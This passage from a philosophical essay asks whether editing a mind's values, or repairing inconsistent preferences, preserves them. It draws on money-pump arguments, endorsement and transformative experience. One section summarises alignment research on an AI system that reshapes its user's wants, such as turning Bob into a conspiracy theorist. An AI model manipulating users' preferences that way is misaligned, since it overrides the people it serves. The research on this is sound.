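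That works only for a reader who knows what the parts of the code mean. A variable named "chance of winning" might stand for something else, and the parts of a brain have no labels at all. Researchers have to infer what a signal means from what it does, as Robinson and Berridge did when they took paw-licking as a sign that rats liked the salt. This is good evidence, and it makes it very hard to believe that Ruth hates her daughter, but it still depends on an assumption about what liking looks like.

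Some philosophers think such assumptions are more than clues. Lewis (1974), in *Radical interpretation*, imagines that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl and have to work out what he believes, wants and means. Lewis uses this task to dramatize his question of how, and how far, the physical facts about Karl determine the facts about his mind. Donald Davidson raised a similar question about someone interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, and argued that the interpreter has to treat the speaker as mostly consistent and mostly right about the world. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation* discusses both theories.

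On this kind of view, known as interpretivism, wanting something just means that the best interpretation of you includes that want. The rules of good interpretation are then part of what it is to have values. The reading on which Ruth always does what she least wants is false because it is a bad interpretation, not because it is an unlikely theory about a hidden fact.

Interpretivists need more evidence than a person's choices. Some theorems in decision theory appear to show that choices, if they are consistent enough, determine both beliefs and desires. Elliott argues in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation* that they don't, and that Lewis was right to think the same choices fit very different beliefs and desires. Lewis bases interpretation on all the physical facts, including those about the brain.

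Even then, interpretivism rules out absurd readings more easily than reasonable ones. Ruth may have loved her evenings with the radio, or she may have been tired and made the best of it. Both interpretations make her a sensible person, and if they fit equally well, an interpretivist has to accept that there is no fact about which is true. In a postscript, *Radical Interpretation PS*, Lewis suggests handling such cases by crediting Karl with "only what is agreed upon" by the competing interpretations. He also mentions a more daring option, crediting Karl with everything that any of them includes. Ruth would then both love the evenings for their own sake and not love them for their own sake.

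### Situations a mind has never represented

Values may also be indefinite because a mind is limited. People eventually meet things they previously had no way of representing, and they can hardly have had a view of those things beforehand. In Sotala's example, landowners who owned the air above their fields before anyone could fly through it had no opinion about airliners. When people do form a view of something new to them, that view is a new value, or at least a change to an old one.

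Someone might reply that the view already existed before anything prompted it. This is plausible in some cases, such as the rats' response to salt. A general rule can also settle cases nobody has considered, just as the rules of arithmetic settled the sum of 8,374 and 2,951 before anyone added them. A person who objects to all cruelty needs no new value to object to cruelty towards an emulated mind, provided they believe it can suffer.

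A new situation leaves a person's values open only when their existing values conflict or don't clearly apply. A child who hates violence might grow up to be a pacifist, or might decide that only a strong state with a police force can keep people safe. Both are natural ways to develop the same dislike, and which one the child takes may depend on the people they meet as well as on their present values. Similarly, if a second copy of Ruth were running, her values might not determine which copy should phone her daughter.

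### Keeping the comparisons that every completion shares

Ruth could still preserve or lose an indefinite value, even though there is nothing exact to keep, because vague things have clear cases. "Bald" is vague, but a man without a single hair is bald, and putting on a hat doesn't change that. Similarly, a quarrying company can destroy a hill even though the hill has no exact edge.

Broome's definition of "definitely" and Lewis's suggestion about Karl both keep whatever the acceptable versions have in common. Their ideas can be adapted into a test of whether an edit preserves someone's values, though neither philosopher offered them as one. A completion is a full and consistent ranking that agrees with every comparison the person makes before the edit, and C is the set of all such completions. The edit preserves the person's values, in a weak sense, if the edited person prefers X to Y whenever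 X is above Y in every member of C.

The person choosing between law and music makes only one comparison, A+ over A. That leaves five completions, because B can go above A+, level with A+, between A+ and A, level with A, or below A. All five put A+ above A. An edit could therefore leave the person determined to be a clarinettist or determined to be a lawyer, and either result would pass the test. The edit would fail if it left them preferring the lower-paid legal career to the higher-paid one, other things being equal.

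Ruth might definitely prefer a call from her daughter to either the radio or more work, without ranking the radio and the work. Every complete ranking that fits her preferences then puts the call first. The edited Ruth passes the test if she works until midnight but always answers when her daughter rings, and fails if she lets the phone ring because she is busy. So the test gives Ruth something definite to protect, even if there was never a fact about whether she preferred the radio or work.

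This form of preservation leaves a good deal open:

- It doesn't protect the gaps. If being undecided between law and music was part of who someone was, or if Raz is right that some refusals to compare are valuable, an edit can pass the test and still destroy something. A stricter test would require the set of completions to stay the same, but then anyone who simply made up their mind would fail it.
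- It ignores how strongly the person prefers one thing to another, unless the options include gambles. Someone who likes chocolate slightly more than vanilla could come to crave it.
- It depends on which completions fit the person. If the reading on which Ruth hates her daughter counts as acceptable, the completions agree on nothing and every edit passes. The test therefore needs assumptions like Armstrong and Mindermann's, or rules of interpretation like Lewis's, before it can begin.
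- It requires a consistent starting point, because circular preferences have no completion.

The test prevents the agreed comparisons from being lost gradually. Each edit that passes keeps all of them and can only add more, so the original ones would remain even after a thousand such edits. But how the gaps are filled could depend on the order of the edits, and no later edit that reopened a filled gap would pass.

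This test also counts an improvement as a failure to preserve values if it reverses a definite ranking. Someone who definitely ranked their own comfort above the freedom of slaves, and later came to rank the slaves' freedom higher, would fail the test, though they may be very glad of the change.

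## Whether removing inconsistencies preserves values or chooses new ones

Ruth might ask the engineer to remove the contradictions in her preferences before changing anything else, so that she could check every later edit against one consistent ranking. Some philosophers and AI researchers think that a mind able to edit itself would have reason to become consistent anyway, because inconsistent preferences can make it lose out on things it wants. But there is usually more than one way to remove a contradiction, and each would leave Ruth with a different ranking.

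### Paying to go round in a circle

In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Johan Gustafsson (2022) imagines an academic in 1955 who has been offered a full professorship at $5,000, but could instead be an associate professor at $5,500 or an assistant professor at $6,000. He prefers the full post to the associate one, and the associate post to the assistant one, because each time he gains prestige for only $500 less in salary. But he prefers the assistant post to the full one, because the $1,000 difference in salary matters more to him than the prestige. The dean charges $20 for each swap. The academic swaps the full post for the assistant one, then the assistant post for the associate one, and finally the associate post for the full one, so he ends up with the post he started with and $60 less.

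An academic who knew that exactly three offers were coming would escape. He would see that if he gave up the assistant professorship, he would pay again and end up back as a full professor. He would rather stay an assistant professor, so he would stop after one swap, having paid $20 for a job he prefers to his original one.

Gustafsson therefore describes a better trap. The dean again makes up to three offers, but stops as soon as the academic accepts one:

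1. Pay $20 and keep the full post.
2. Swap it for the associate post.
3. Swap it for the assistant post.

The academic reasons backwards from the last offer. He would accept the assistant post if he reached that offer, so refusing the associate post would make him an assistant professor. He would rather be an associate professor, so he would accept that offer too. Refusing to pay the $20 would therefore make him an associate professor. He would rather pay and stay a full professor, so he does, even though he could have kept that post for free by refusing every offer.

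The argument assumes that a small fee doesn't reverse his preferences, and that at each step he considers only what he can still get. Gustafsson holds that preferences are irrational if some possible situation would force a person who has them to choose irrationally, even if that situation never arises. He isn't predicting that anyone will meet such a dean, and Ruth could have circular preferences all her life without losing anything by them.

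The academic prefers the assistant post to the full one, the full post to the associate one, and the associate post to the assistant one. To break this circle, he has to reverse one of these preferences, and any of them will do. The post he had ranked lower in that pair then becomes his first choice. The dean can't exploit any of the resulting rankings, so the money pump gives the academic a reason to change his mind but no reason to favour any particular job.

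Researchers often blame inconsistent preferences on errors in fast, automatic thinking, which slower, logical thinking could correct. Staras (2019) objects that these researchers have barely tried to explain how slower thinking would make preferences consistent. The academic may not have made an error that reasoning could find, since each of his comparisons seems sensible on its own.

### Paying for a gap

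Incomplete preferences are harder to exploit. Elliott Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, gives the example of someone who can't rank a Fabergé egg against her long-lost wedding album, even if the egg comes with an extra dollar. Suppose she swaps the egg and the dollar for the album, and later swaps the album for the egg alone. Neither swap goes against her preferences, but she ends up a dollar poorer.

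She could have avoided the loss by keeping the album. Gustafsson tries to construct a case in which her preferences leave her no way out. Applied to the egg, it has a dealer who makes up to four offers and stops as soon as she accepts one:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

Suppose she follows a precautionary rule of never refusing an offer if refusing might leave her worse off and can't leave her better off. If she reached the last offer, she might accept or refuse it, because she doesn't rank the egg against the album less a dollar. She would therefore accept the album when it was free, since waiting might cost her a dollar and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the album. When asked for $2, she might pay or refuse, because she doesn't rank the egg less $2 against the album. So she pays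 the $1 at the start for an egg she already had, since refusing might cost her $2 and couldn't get her anything she prefers to the egg less $1.

The rule of precaution is the weak point. She could refuse every offer and never have to choose something she liked less. Gustafsson thinks she can't rely on this, because only her remaining options should guide her. What she could have had earlier is a sunk cost, like the price of a ticket to a bad film.

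Thornley proposes a policy that does take the past into account by never choosing something you like less than an option you have already turned down. Someone who gave up the egg and the dollar would then keep the album instead of taking the egg alone. Someone who refused the free album would never pay a dollar for it, so she would need no precaution.

The policy never makes her act against her preferences, as long as she knows what offers are coming, thinks ahead and has no circular preferences. It could do so only by forbidding her favourite remaining option because that option is worse than something she turned down earlier. Her other remaining options would be even worse, so she would have foreseen the problem and not turned the earlier option down.

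People are right to ignore sunk costs when considering them would lead to a worse choice now. Here it wouldn't, because she doesn't like the album any less than the egg. She can let the past break the tie, so Thornley has the stronger argument here.

Thornley found no theorem proving that agents risk needless losses unless they act as if they maximize expected utility, though people in AI safety often claim that such theorems exist. The best-known candidate, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, assumes complete preferences and doesn't involve losses. Money-pump arguments are supposed to show that agents who don't act this way risk such losses, but they need further premises, such as Gustafsson's assumption about the past.

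The reason for the gap may also matter. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson argues that the money-pump argument for transitive preferences fails if rational preferences can be incomplete, but works if they must be complete and are merely indeterminate. So Raz and Broome's disagreement over whether hard comparisons are impossible or only vague affects which money-pump arguments succeed.

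### Gaining by commitment

An agent that avoids losses might still miss gains. In *Why Not Subagents?*, John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023) imagine sharing a pizza that they will exchange only if both prefer the new one. Together they act like a single agent with incomplete preferences. John gives mushroom 2 points, pepperoni 3 and anchovy 1. David gives mushroom 1, pepperoni 2 and anchovy 3. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about where to rank anchovy.

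Suppose that half the time they have a mushroom pizza and can swap it for anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni. John vetoes the swap to anchovy and David vetoes the swap to pepperoni. They end up with mushroom half the time and anchovy half the time, worth 1.5 on average to John and 2 to David. If they agree beforehand to accept both swaps, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, worth 2 on average to John and 2.5 to David. Both gain from the agreement, and together they now have a complete ranking of the three pizzas.

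If the chance to swap anchovy for pepperoni came up three times as often as the other swap, this agreement would lower David's average from 2.5 to 2.25. Wentworth and Lorell solve this with a lottery held in advance, which here would give David a one in three chance of losing his veto. On average the pair then gain as much anchovy as they give up, and each is better off by 0.25. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a mind with gaps like these has a reason to commit itself to a complete ranking, or to edit itself until it has one.

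*Why Not Subagents?* assumes that John and David expect the same offers, and that they plan ahead when they make their agreement but not when they trade. In a comment, Thornley replies that an agent that always planned ahead would get the gain without any commitment, because it would accept anchovy in order to swap it for pepperoni. Thornley adds that an agent that never planned ahead wouldn't know about the gain, so it would have no reason to change. Wentworth answers that an agent can plan ahead without knowing which offers will come. Thornley thinks such an agent could treat the future as a lottery and still avoid any plan that was worse than another.

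Another commenter points out that the argument works only for decisions that can be reversed and that come up repeatedly. Choosing a career or deleting part of one's mind may meet neither condition.

So a mind with gaps in its preferences doesn't have to fill them, but it may have no reason to keep them either. Wentworth points out that the agents in Thornley's examples are indifferent to having their gaps filled, and Thornley accepts that this is a problem. Filling a gap doesn't make the agent do anything it now dislikes. Some people may welcome it, since *On the aversion to incomplete preferences* proposes a model in which people dislike unsettled preferences. Ruth would have a reason to protect her gaps only if she valued being undecided, as Raz thinks people sometimes do.

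### Whether the gaps fill themselves

Thornley's policy makes past choices restrict later ones, so Ruth's choices might gradually add up to a complete ranking even if she never commits herself to one. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, studies this possibility with a more general rule. The agent considers all the plans it could still carry out and discards any that are worse than another. It then chooses freely among the rest, except that it avoids any plan that was worse than one it could have chosen earlier. Petersen proves that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even when chance affects the outcomes.

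If no new options appear, the agent stays as free as it was to choose between things it can't rank. New options can restrict that freedom. For example, someone who gives up the egg and the dollar for the album must refuse a later, unexpected offer of the egg alone. But Petersen proves that if the options fall into separate groups, and the agent can compare any two options in the same group but none in different groups, it will always be free to choose between the best options from each group.

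Most people's preferences don't divide their options into separate groups with no comparisons between them. Someone who can't decide between law and music would probably choose law if it paid fifty times as much. They can therefore compare the very well-paid legal career with both original careers, so law and music aren't in separate groups and Petersen's limit doesn't apply.

Petersen also imagines a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule sets off towards the hay, its destination is predictable, but that doesn't mean it has come to prefer hay. Wentworth, commenting on Petersen's article, replies that the mule acts from then on as if it does prefer hay, so the gap in its preferences closed at the start. Petersen answers that the mule might choose differently if it faced the same choice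 again.

This seems right, and it lets Ruth leave the radio and work unranked, since she could toss a coin between them each night. If the engineer tossed the coin once and made the result permanent, Ruth would have a preference she didn't have before.

### One weight for two places

An engineer who wants a single ranking needs a source for the numbers. Suppose Paul chooses restaurants by comfort and curiosity. At home he weights comfort at 0.7 and curiosity at 0.3, and abroad he reverses the weights. Restaurant X serves familiar food in a quiet room, and scores 10 for comfort and 4 for curiosity. Restaurant Y is loud and unfamiliar, and scores 5 for comfort and 9 for curiosity.

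| Where Paul is | Restaurant X | Restaurant Y |
|---|---|---|
| At home | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 8.2 | 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.2 |
| Abroad | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8 | 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 9 = 7.8 |

Paul picks X at home and Y abroad. Now the engineer gives comfort a single weight w, and curiosity 1 − w. X scores 4 + 6w and Y scores 9 − 4w, so they are equal when w is 0.5. If w is higher, Paul picks X everywhere and eats familiar food in Lisbon, and if it is lower, he picks Y everywhere and gives up his quiet dinners at home.

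Nothing about Paul determines which weight is right. The average of his two weights on comfort is 0.5, so X and Y tie. If Paul spends eleven months of the year at home, the engineer could weight the average by time and get (11 × 0.7 + 1 × 0.3) ÷ 12, or about 0.67, so X wins. If Paul's job had kept him abroad for most of that year, the same method would have picked Y.

The engineer could also refuse to choose a weight. Nau shows in *The shape of incomplete preferences* that if a person's preferences don't have to be complete, a set of utilities represents them instead of a single one. Paul's set might include every weight on comfort from 0.3 to 0.7. Some of those weights rank X above Y and others rank Y above X, so the two would be unranked. This is more cautious than choosing one weight, but it also changes Paul, because he used to have a definite preference about where to eat.

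### Place as part of what Paul wants

Paul could object that there was nothing to repair. He wants quiet dinners at home and adventurous ones abroad, so he has four outcomes to rank instead of two. One utility function covers them all: 8.2 for X at home, 7.8 for Y abroad, 6.2 for Y at home and 5.8 for X abroad.

His bookings would show whether he is right. Suppose he is at home in March and books a dinner for a trip in June. If he books Y, he has the same preference about that dinner before and during the trip. If he books X and then pays $10 on arrival to change to Y, his preference about the same dinner has reversed. A booking company could collect the $10 on every trip.

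If any difference in circumstances could make two outcomes different, Paul's defence would excuse every apparent inconsistency. The academic could claim, for example, that a full professorship is a different job after two swaps. Gustafsson therefore treats two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other.

He applies this to someone who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences may not be circular, because staying at home may be cowardly only when the alternative is mountaineering. A rational person can care about being a coward, so staying at home as a coward is a different outcome from staying at home without being one. But Gustafsson thinks that a rational person can't care about the list of alternatives for its own sake. If this person also prefers mountaineering to staying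 at home without being a coward, the preferences are circular.

Anyone using this rule has to judge what it is reasonable to care about, and they can't get that judgement from a record of choices. Most people would accept that dinner in Lisbon is different from dinner at home, but hardly anyone would accept that the keyboard in the pricing experiments is a different product for someone whose identity number ends in 99.

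Ruth's tiredness is a harder case. If a quiet evening when she is tired is a different outcome from a quiet evening when she is rested, her preference for the radio when tired may be consistent with her preference for work when rested. Deleting the fatigue wouldn't change either preference, but only the preference for work would ever apply.

### Voting, weighting and bargaining

When motives really conflict, the engineer needs a rule to resolve the conflict. Suppose Ruth's love of quiet, her curiosity and her ambition all affect what she does after nine, and she could listen to the radio, work or take an evening class. The engineer scores each option by how well it satisfies each motive.

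| | Radio | Work | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Love of quiet | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Curiosity | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| Ambition | 1 | 10 | 5 |
| First choices | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Sum | 13 | 16 | 15 |
| Product | 36 | 80 | 125 |

If each motive has one vote, the radio beats either alternative by two to one. If the engineer weights the motives equally and adds up their scores, work wins. A bargaining rule from the mathematician John Nash picks the option with the highest product of gains, measured from what each side would get without an agreement. If each motive would get 0 without an agreement, the class wins, because it doesn't leave any motive with a very low score.

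Each rule depends on something that Ruth may never have settled:

- Voting depends on how the engineer counts motives. If her love of quiet and her curiosity were really one motive, the vote between the radio and work would be a tie.
- Adding depends on a common scale. Multiplying all of ambition's scores by 0.4 doesn't change what would satisfy her ambition best, but the radio would then win with 12.4, against 12 for the class and 10 for work.
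- Bargaining depends on what happens without an agreement. Rescaling makes no difference to which product is highest. But if Ruth would otherwise go on listening to the radio, both of the other options would leave her love of quiet and her curiosity less satisfied, so there would be no agreement and the radio would stay.

These methods are only calculations that an engineer might use, since a love of quiet can't literally vote or bargain. If shard theory is right, Ruth's brain already does something like weighting, but the weights change through the day, so the engineer would still have to choose among them. Similarly, Wentworth and Lorell don't establish which complete ranking a system with many gaps will end up with. They treat this as a bargaining problem.

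### When a repair creates a value

Repairing an inconsistency corrects a mistake only if something about the person already determines which of the conflicting preferences should go. Suppose someone wants the cheaper of two phone contracts but adds up the charges wrongly and picks the more expensive one. Correcting the sum changes their choice but not what they want. The academic, however, could break his circle in three ways, and nothing in the story favours any of them. If Paul always books Y for his trips, he has no contradiction to repair, so giving him a single weight would only take away something he values.

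When a person decides which of their conflicting preferences was the mistake, their answer may depend on how someone points out the conflict. In Lichtenstein and Slovic's experiment, a student who chose the safe bet but asked a higher price for the long shot could have resolved the conflict by changing either answer. He might have changed whichever one the experimenter mentioned first.

The engineer could check for this by running several copies of the emulated Ruth, with her permission, and describing the conflict to each in a different way. If they all gave up the same preference, that preference was probably a mistake. If half of them kept the radio and half kept work, her existing values probably didn't settle the question, and any edit that settled it would create a preference.

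Economists have a similar difficulty when they try to work out what is good for people whose choices are inconsistent. Fleurbaey and Schokkaert (2012) note that some economists have proposed rankings based on those choices, but that the rankings are incomplete. We should expect this if correcting people's mistakes doesn't answer questions they had never settled.

Creating a value isn't necessarily bad. Ruth might be glad to have her evenings settled, and a new preference for the class might not contradict anything she definitely wanted. But the engineer should tell her that the edit involves a choice. If she hears only that it removed an inconsistency, she may come to believe she had wanted the class all along, much as people in the choice-blindness experiments defended choosing faces they had rejected.

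## Approval by the earlier self as the test of preservation

An engineer who tells Ruth that an edit involves a choice can also ask whether she wants it. One proposal, known as endorsement, is that an edit preserves her values if she approves of it beforehand, knowing what it will do. The test is attractive because she only has to say yes or no, so nobody has to describe her values exactly.

Her answer may depend on the kind of change. The AI alignment researcher Nora Ammann distinguishes replacement, development and refinement. In replacement, a new value takes the place of an old one, as when a meat-eater comes to think that animals matter morally and becomes a vegetarian. In development, a person gains a value and keeps the old ones. Someone who admires courage, for example, might come to care about compassion as well. In refinement, an existing value becomes more detailed. Someone who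 took honesty to mean not saying false things may decide that it also forbids misleading people with true statements.

Refinement is easy to approve of, because the new version can look like what the person meant all along. But Ammann counts it as a real change of value only if it could have gone differently, as it could have here. The same woman might have decided that white lies are harmless, or that honesty counts for little when people are honest only out of duty. If her younger self would have approved of each of these conclusions, her approval doesn't show which one followed from her values. Development is easy to approve of too, unless the new value competes with an old one for time or attention. Replacement is harder to approve of. A contented meat-eater would probably refuse a pill that made him a vegetarian, although many vegetarians are glad they changed. He would approve only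 if he already had doubts about eating meat, or wanted something else that the change would bring.

### One large pill and a hundred small ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky's standard example is Gandhi refusing a pill that would make him want to kill people. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* gives him the same reason that the book-loving program had for refusing the arsonist's edit. It adds that wanting to keep your preferences is different from having the skill to keep them. Gandhi might refuse the murder pill but later take another pill whose effects he misjudged.

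Scott Alexander, in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), replaces the single pill with a series of weak ones. Gandhi would refuse the murder pill even for $1 million. But suppose each weak pill removes only 1 per cent of his original reluctance to kill, and he gets $1 million for each one he takes. The first seems like a good deal, because a man with 99 per cent of Gandhi's reluctance isn't going to kill anyone, and he can give the money to charity. Gandhi might decide to take five pills and stop at 95 per cent. But the person who decides about the sixth pill is 95-per-cent Gandhi, who cares slightly less about pacifism and doesn't mind falling to 90. If each successive Gandhi accepts another 5-point drop, he ends up killing people.

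Some invented numbers show how this can happen without anyone making a mistake. Suppose that each Gandhi counts $1 million as a benefit of 1, and counts a fall of d percentage points below his own present level as a harm of d² ÷ 10. The original Gandhi then scores the pills as follows:

| Pills taken | Benefit | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
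| 100 | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

Five pills is the best number for the original Gandhi. But 95-per-cent Gandhi measures harm relative to his own 95 per cent, so the sixth pill is worth 0.9 to him, just as the first was to the original. The same is true of every later pill. Each version of Gandhi therefore approves of the pill he takes, yet the original scores the whole series at −900.

The trouble arises because each Gandhi measures harm from his current values. If each measured it from the original 100 per cent, the sixth pill would bring a benefit of 1 and an extra harm of 1.1, so he would stop at five. He would also be safe if he expected the first pill to lead to all the others, because he would compare −900 with 0 and refuse it, as the realistic agents of Everitt and colleagues would. But he would then give up the $5 million for the first five pills, whose effects he was happy to accept.

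Ruth's engineer could offer her a similar series of changes, removing 1 per cent of her fatigue each night. Even if she would have refused the whole change at once, she might agree to every step, because each night she would miss the radio a little less.

### A line fixed in advance

Alexander's remedy is for Gandhi to choose a limit before he starts and give himself a reason not to cross it. He could swear to take only five pills, or give a friend his most treasured possessions to destroy if he takes a sixth. Alexander calls this a Schelling fence, because it relies on a Schelling point, an arbitrary point that gains special importance as a dividing line. He uses the same method to stop playing a computer game. At midnight, ten more minutes always seem worth it, and at ten past they seem worth it again. If he decides early in the evening to stop at midnight, he can tell himself that going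 past it probably means playing all night.

The penalty has to deter the person who will face it. On the numbers above, 95-per-cent Gandhi would gain 2.5 by taking five more pills. He will stop if his possessions are worth 3 to him, but if they are worth only 2, he will take the pills and let his friend destroy them. The original Gandhi should therefore choose possessions that he will still care about after the first five pills.

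A fence also has a drawback, because it holds even when crossing it would be a good idea. Suppose the sixth pill came with enough money to end a famine. The original Gandhi might have wanted to allow that, but once he allows exceptions, his later selves can argue about what counts as one. A fence can also protect bad values, since a slave-owner could use one to make sure he never freed anybody.

Ruth's values also have no scale. She could tell the engineer to stop after five nights, but losing a twentieth of her fatigue might end her love of the radio or leave it unchanged.

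### Binding a later self

Gandhi's fence binds his later self, who will soon disagree with him. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, imagines a similar case that spans decades. A young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century will inherit vast estates in a few years. He wants to give the land to the peasants but knows that his ideals may fade, so he signs a document that will give it away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. If he loses his ideals, he says, she should think that he has ceased to exist and regard her husband as "his corrupted later self". In middle age he does lose them, and he asks her to revoke the document.

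Most people think that someone of sound mind can release others from promises made to him. If a smoker makes you promise never to give him cigarettes, you may refuse when he begs for one, but that is because addiction clouds his judgement. The Russian's judgement isn't clouded. Having told his wife to ignore his later requests doesn't stop him from releasing her, either. If a general orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary, but then orders a retreat, they should retreat. According to Parfit, the wife can believe that she is still bound only if she thinks she made her promise to someone else, the young man she loved, and that her middle-aged husband can't release her on his behalf.

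Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, accepts this way of talking for the sake of argument and finds that it undermines the young man's plan. If the older man is a different self, the younger one had no right to give away his land, since a promise can bind only the self who makes it. Twenty years have probably changed the wife as well, so her promise may no longer bind her. Her marriage vows may not bind her either, in which case she isn't the wife whose consent the document requires. If the selves are only partly distinct, the wife would keep some of her obligation, and the husband would keep some of his right to release her from it. Beck says that how these balance "is anybody's guess".

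Ruth might want to bind her rested self in the same way, perhaps by making the engineer promise to restore the fatigue if she stops phoning her daughter. But the rested Ruth can presumably change her mind if she is the same person, and if she is someone else, it is hard to see why the tired Ruth should decide how she lives.

### Approving of something unknown

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the opening chapter of *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul considers people who, unlike the Russian, can't know what they would become. In her example, you have one chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it, and they say that life now has a meaning it never had before, but that you have to be a vampire to understand. You can't imagine the life well enough to compare it with your own, and your friends' enthusiasm is weak evidence because they now have the preferences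 of vampires.

Paul thinks that some real decisions are like this. Someone who has never tasted durian, a strong-smelling fruit that some people adore and others find disgusting, can't decide by taste whether to have it for breakfast instead of pineapple. That choice doesn't matter much, so they can toss a coin. The choice matters far more when a man born deaf considers an implant that would let him hear, or when someone considers having a first child. These experiences teach people something they couldn't have learned otherwise, and change what they care about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* adds falling in love, which can change a person's main plans as well as whom they want to be with.

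Ruth knows what it is like to be rested after a good night's sleep, but not what it is like never to get tired. If she approves of the edit, she may be approving of something she has imagined wrongly.

Paul suggests basing the choice on whether you want to discover who you will become. *Choosing to be changed* objects that this alone overlooks a person's existing identity and moral reasons. A father who is curious about being a vampire should presumably also think about his children. Paul's suggestion may be good advice, but it does little to help the approval test, because someone can agree to find out what they will value without approving of the values that result.

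The philosopher Agnes Callard argues that people can reasonably aim at values they only partly grasp, which she calls aspiration. One of Ammann's examples is a man who falls asleep at a jazz concert but suspects, from his friend's love of the music, that he is missing something. He listens carefully for several weeks, struggles at first, and eventually loves it too. When he began, he couldn't have said what was good about jazz, but he had some idea of what he was looking for and could check his progress. Ammann contrasts him with a woman who joins a cult that worships jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both end up with the same taste, but only the man could have stopped or changed course at any point.

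This suggests that Ruth should make the edit slowly, so that she can learn about life without fatigue while she can still turn back. But Gandhi could have stopped after any pill, and he still became a murderer. The original Gandhi never wanted that outcome, whereas the man wanted from the beginning to love jazz. A slow change with chances to stop gives better evidence of approval only if someone keeps comparing the change with the person's original aim.

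### Asking the later self

If the earlier self knows too little, perhaps the later self should judge. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein propose such a test for nudges, which are ways of presenting a choice that steer people without removing any options. Roughly, a government may nudge people if they would judge afterwards that the nudge had left them better off. Pettigrew (2022), in *Nudging for changing selves*, describes someone who would rather stay childless. The government nudges him into adopting, he becomes devoted to the child, and he is glad of the nudge. The nudge passes the test, but only because it created the values by which he judges it. Similarly, when a patient approves of a treatment that changed what the patient wants, doctors have to consider whether the treatment itself produced the approval.

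Being glad afterwards can even justify a choice that almost everyone would call a mistake. Pettigrew adapts a case from the philosopher Elizabeth Harman in which a woman, Deborah, has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, her child won't face that risk. But if she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and won't wish for a different one, so she will be glad she didn't wait.

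An obvious repair is to require approval both before and after. This would rule out Deborah's choice and the government's nudge, but it sometimes rules out every option. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, imagines a woman called Cheragh who is thinking of writing a novel. Writing it would raise her literary standards so much that she would consider the book a failure and wish she hadn't written it. If she doesn't write it, she will keep her present standards, know that the book would have met them, and wish she had written it.

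Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the problem mathematically for an AI system that can change what its user wants. In one example, a man called Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but seeing them would turn him into someone who does. By his original preferences the first exposure scores −100, and by his new preferences each later one scores 100. The best policy depends on which Bob keeps score:

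- If the Bob of each moment scores that moment, the system comes out ahead from the third exposure and turns him into a conspiracy theorist.
- If only the final Bob scores, a single exposure is worth it.
- If only the initial Bob scores, the system leaves him alone. But if he had started as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one, even if he later began to change his mind.
- If every possible Bob has to consider the system's behaviour at least as good as doing nothing, the system does nothing.

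Carroll and colleagues compare eight such rules and find flaws in all of them. Some lead the system to influence people in ways they might not want, and others are so cautious that the system can hardly act. The initial self can also misjudge its own future. In another of their examples, a man longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it, and a system that served only his original ambition would keep him at it.

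### Weighting past, present and future selves

Pettigrew suggests treating yourself as a collective of selves with different values instead of choosing one to be the judge. You score an option by taking a weighted average of the utilities that your past, present and future selves would give it. In one of his examples, Aneri is choosing between training as a police officer and working in conservation. Conservation suits her present values better. But police work would probably make her value conformity more, and it would then suit her very slightly better than conservation does now.

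Suppose Aneri's present values give conservation a score of 10 and police work a score of 6. The values she would have as a police officer give police work 11. Ignoring her past selves, let w be the weight of her present self and 1 − w the weight of her future self. If conservation would leave her values as they are, it scores 10 whatever w is. Police work scores 6w + 11(1 − w), or 11 − 5w, so it scores higher than conservation only if w is below 0.2.

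Aneri therefore needs to know how much her present self should count. Parfit argues that it can be rational to care less about a future self to whom you have weaker psychological connections, such as shared memories and intentions. That is a reason to give distant selves less weight, but it doesn't determine how much less.

Finding a common scale is even harder. Doubling all of a self's utilities leaves its preferences unchanged, so the preferences of Aneri the police officer don't determine whether her 11 should be a 22. If it were 22, police work's score would be 22 − 16w, the highest whenever w was below 0.75. Pettigrew considers several ways to set the scale. One gives every self's worst outcome 0 and its best outcome 1, but then a self who is mildly pleased by everything counts as much as one who cares desperately.

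Even with the right weights and scale, Aneri could use the method to choose a job but not to find out whether she would keep her values. If her future self is given enough weight, the job that changes her values ranks highest.

### Which part of a person approves

People are often divided, so an earlier self may not give a single answer about an edit. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that people differ from other animals in having desires about which of their desires should move them to act. An unwilling addict, for example, wants a drug but also wants not to act on that desire. Frankfurt thinks that when such an addict gives in, he can truthfully say that a force other than his own moved him. On this view, a person approves of an edit when their second-order desires, the desires about desires, favour it.

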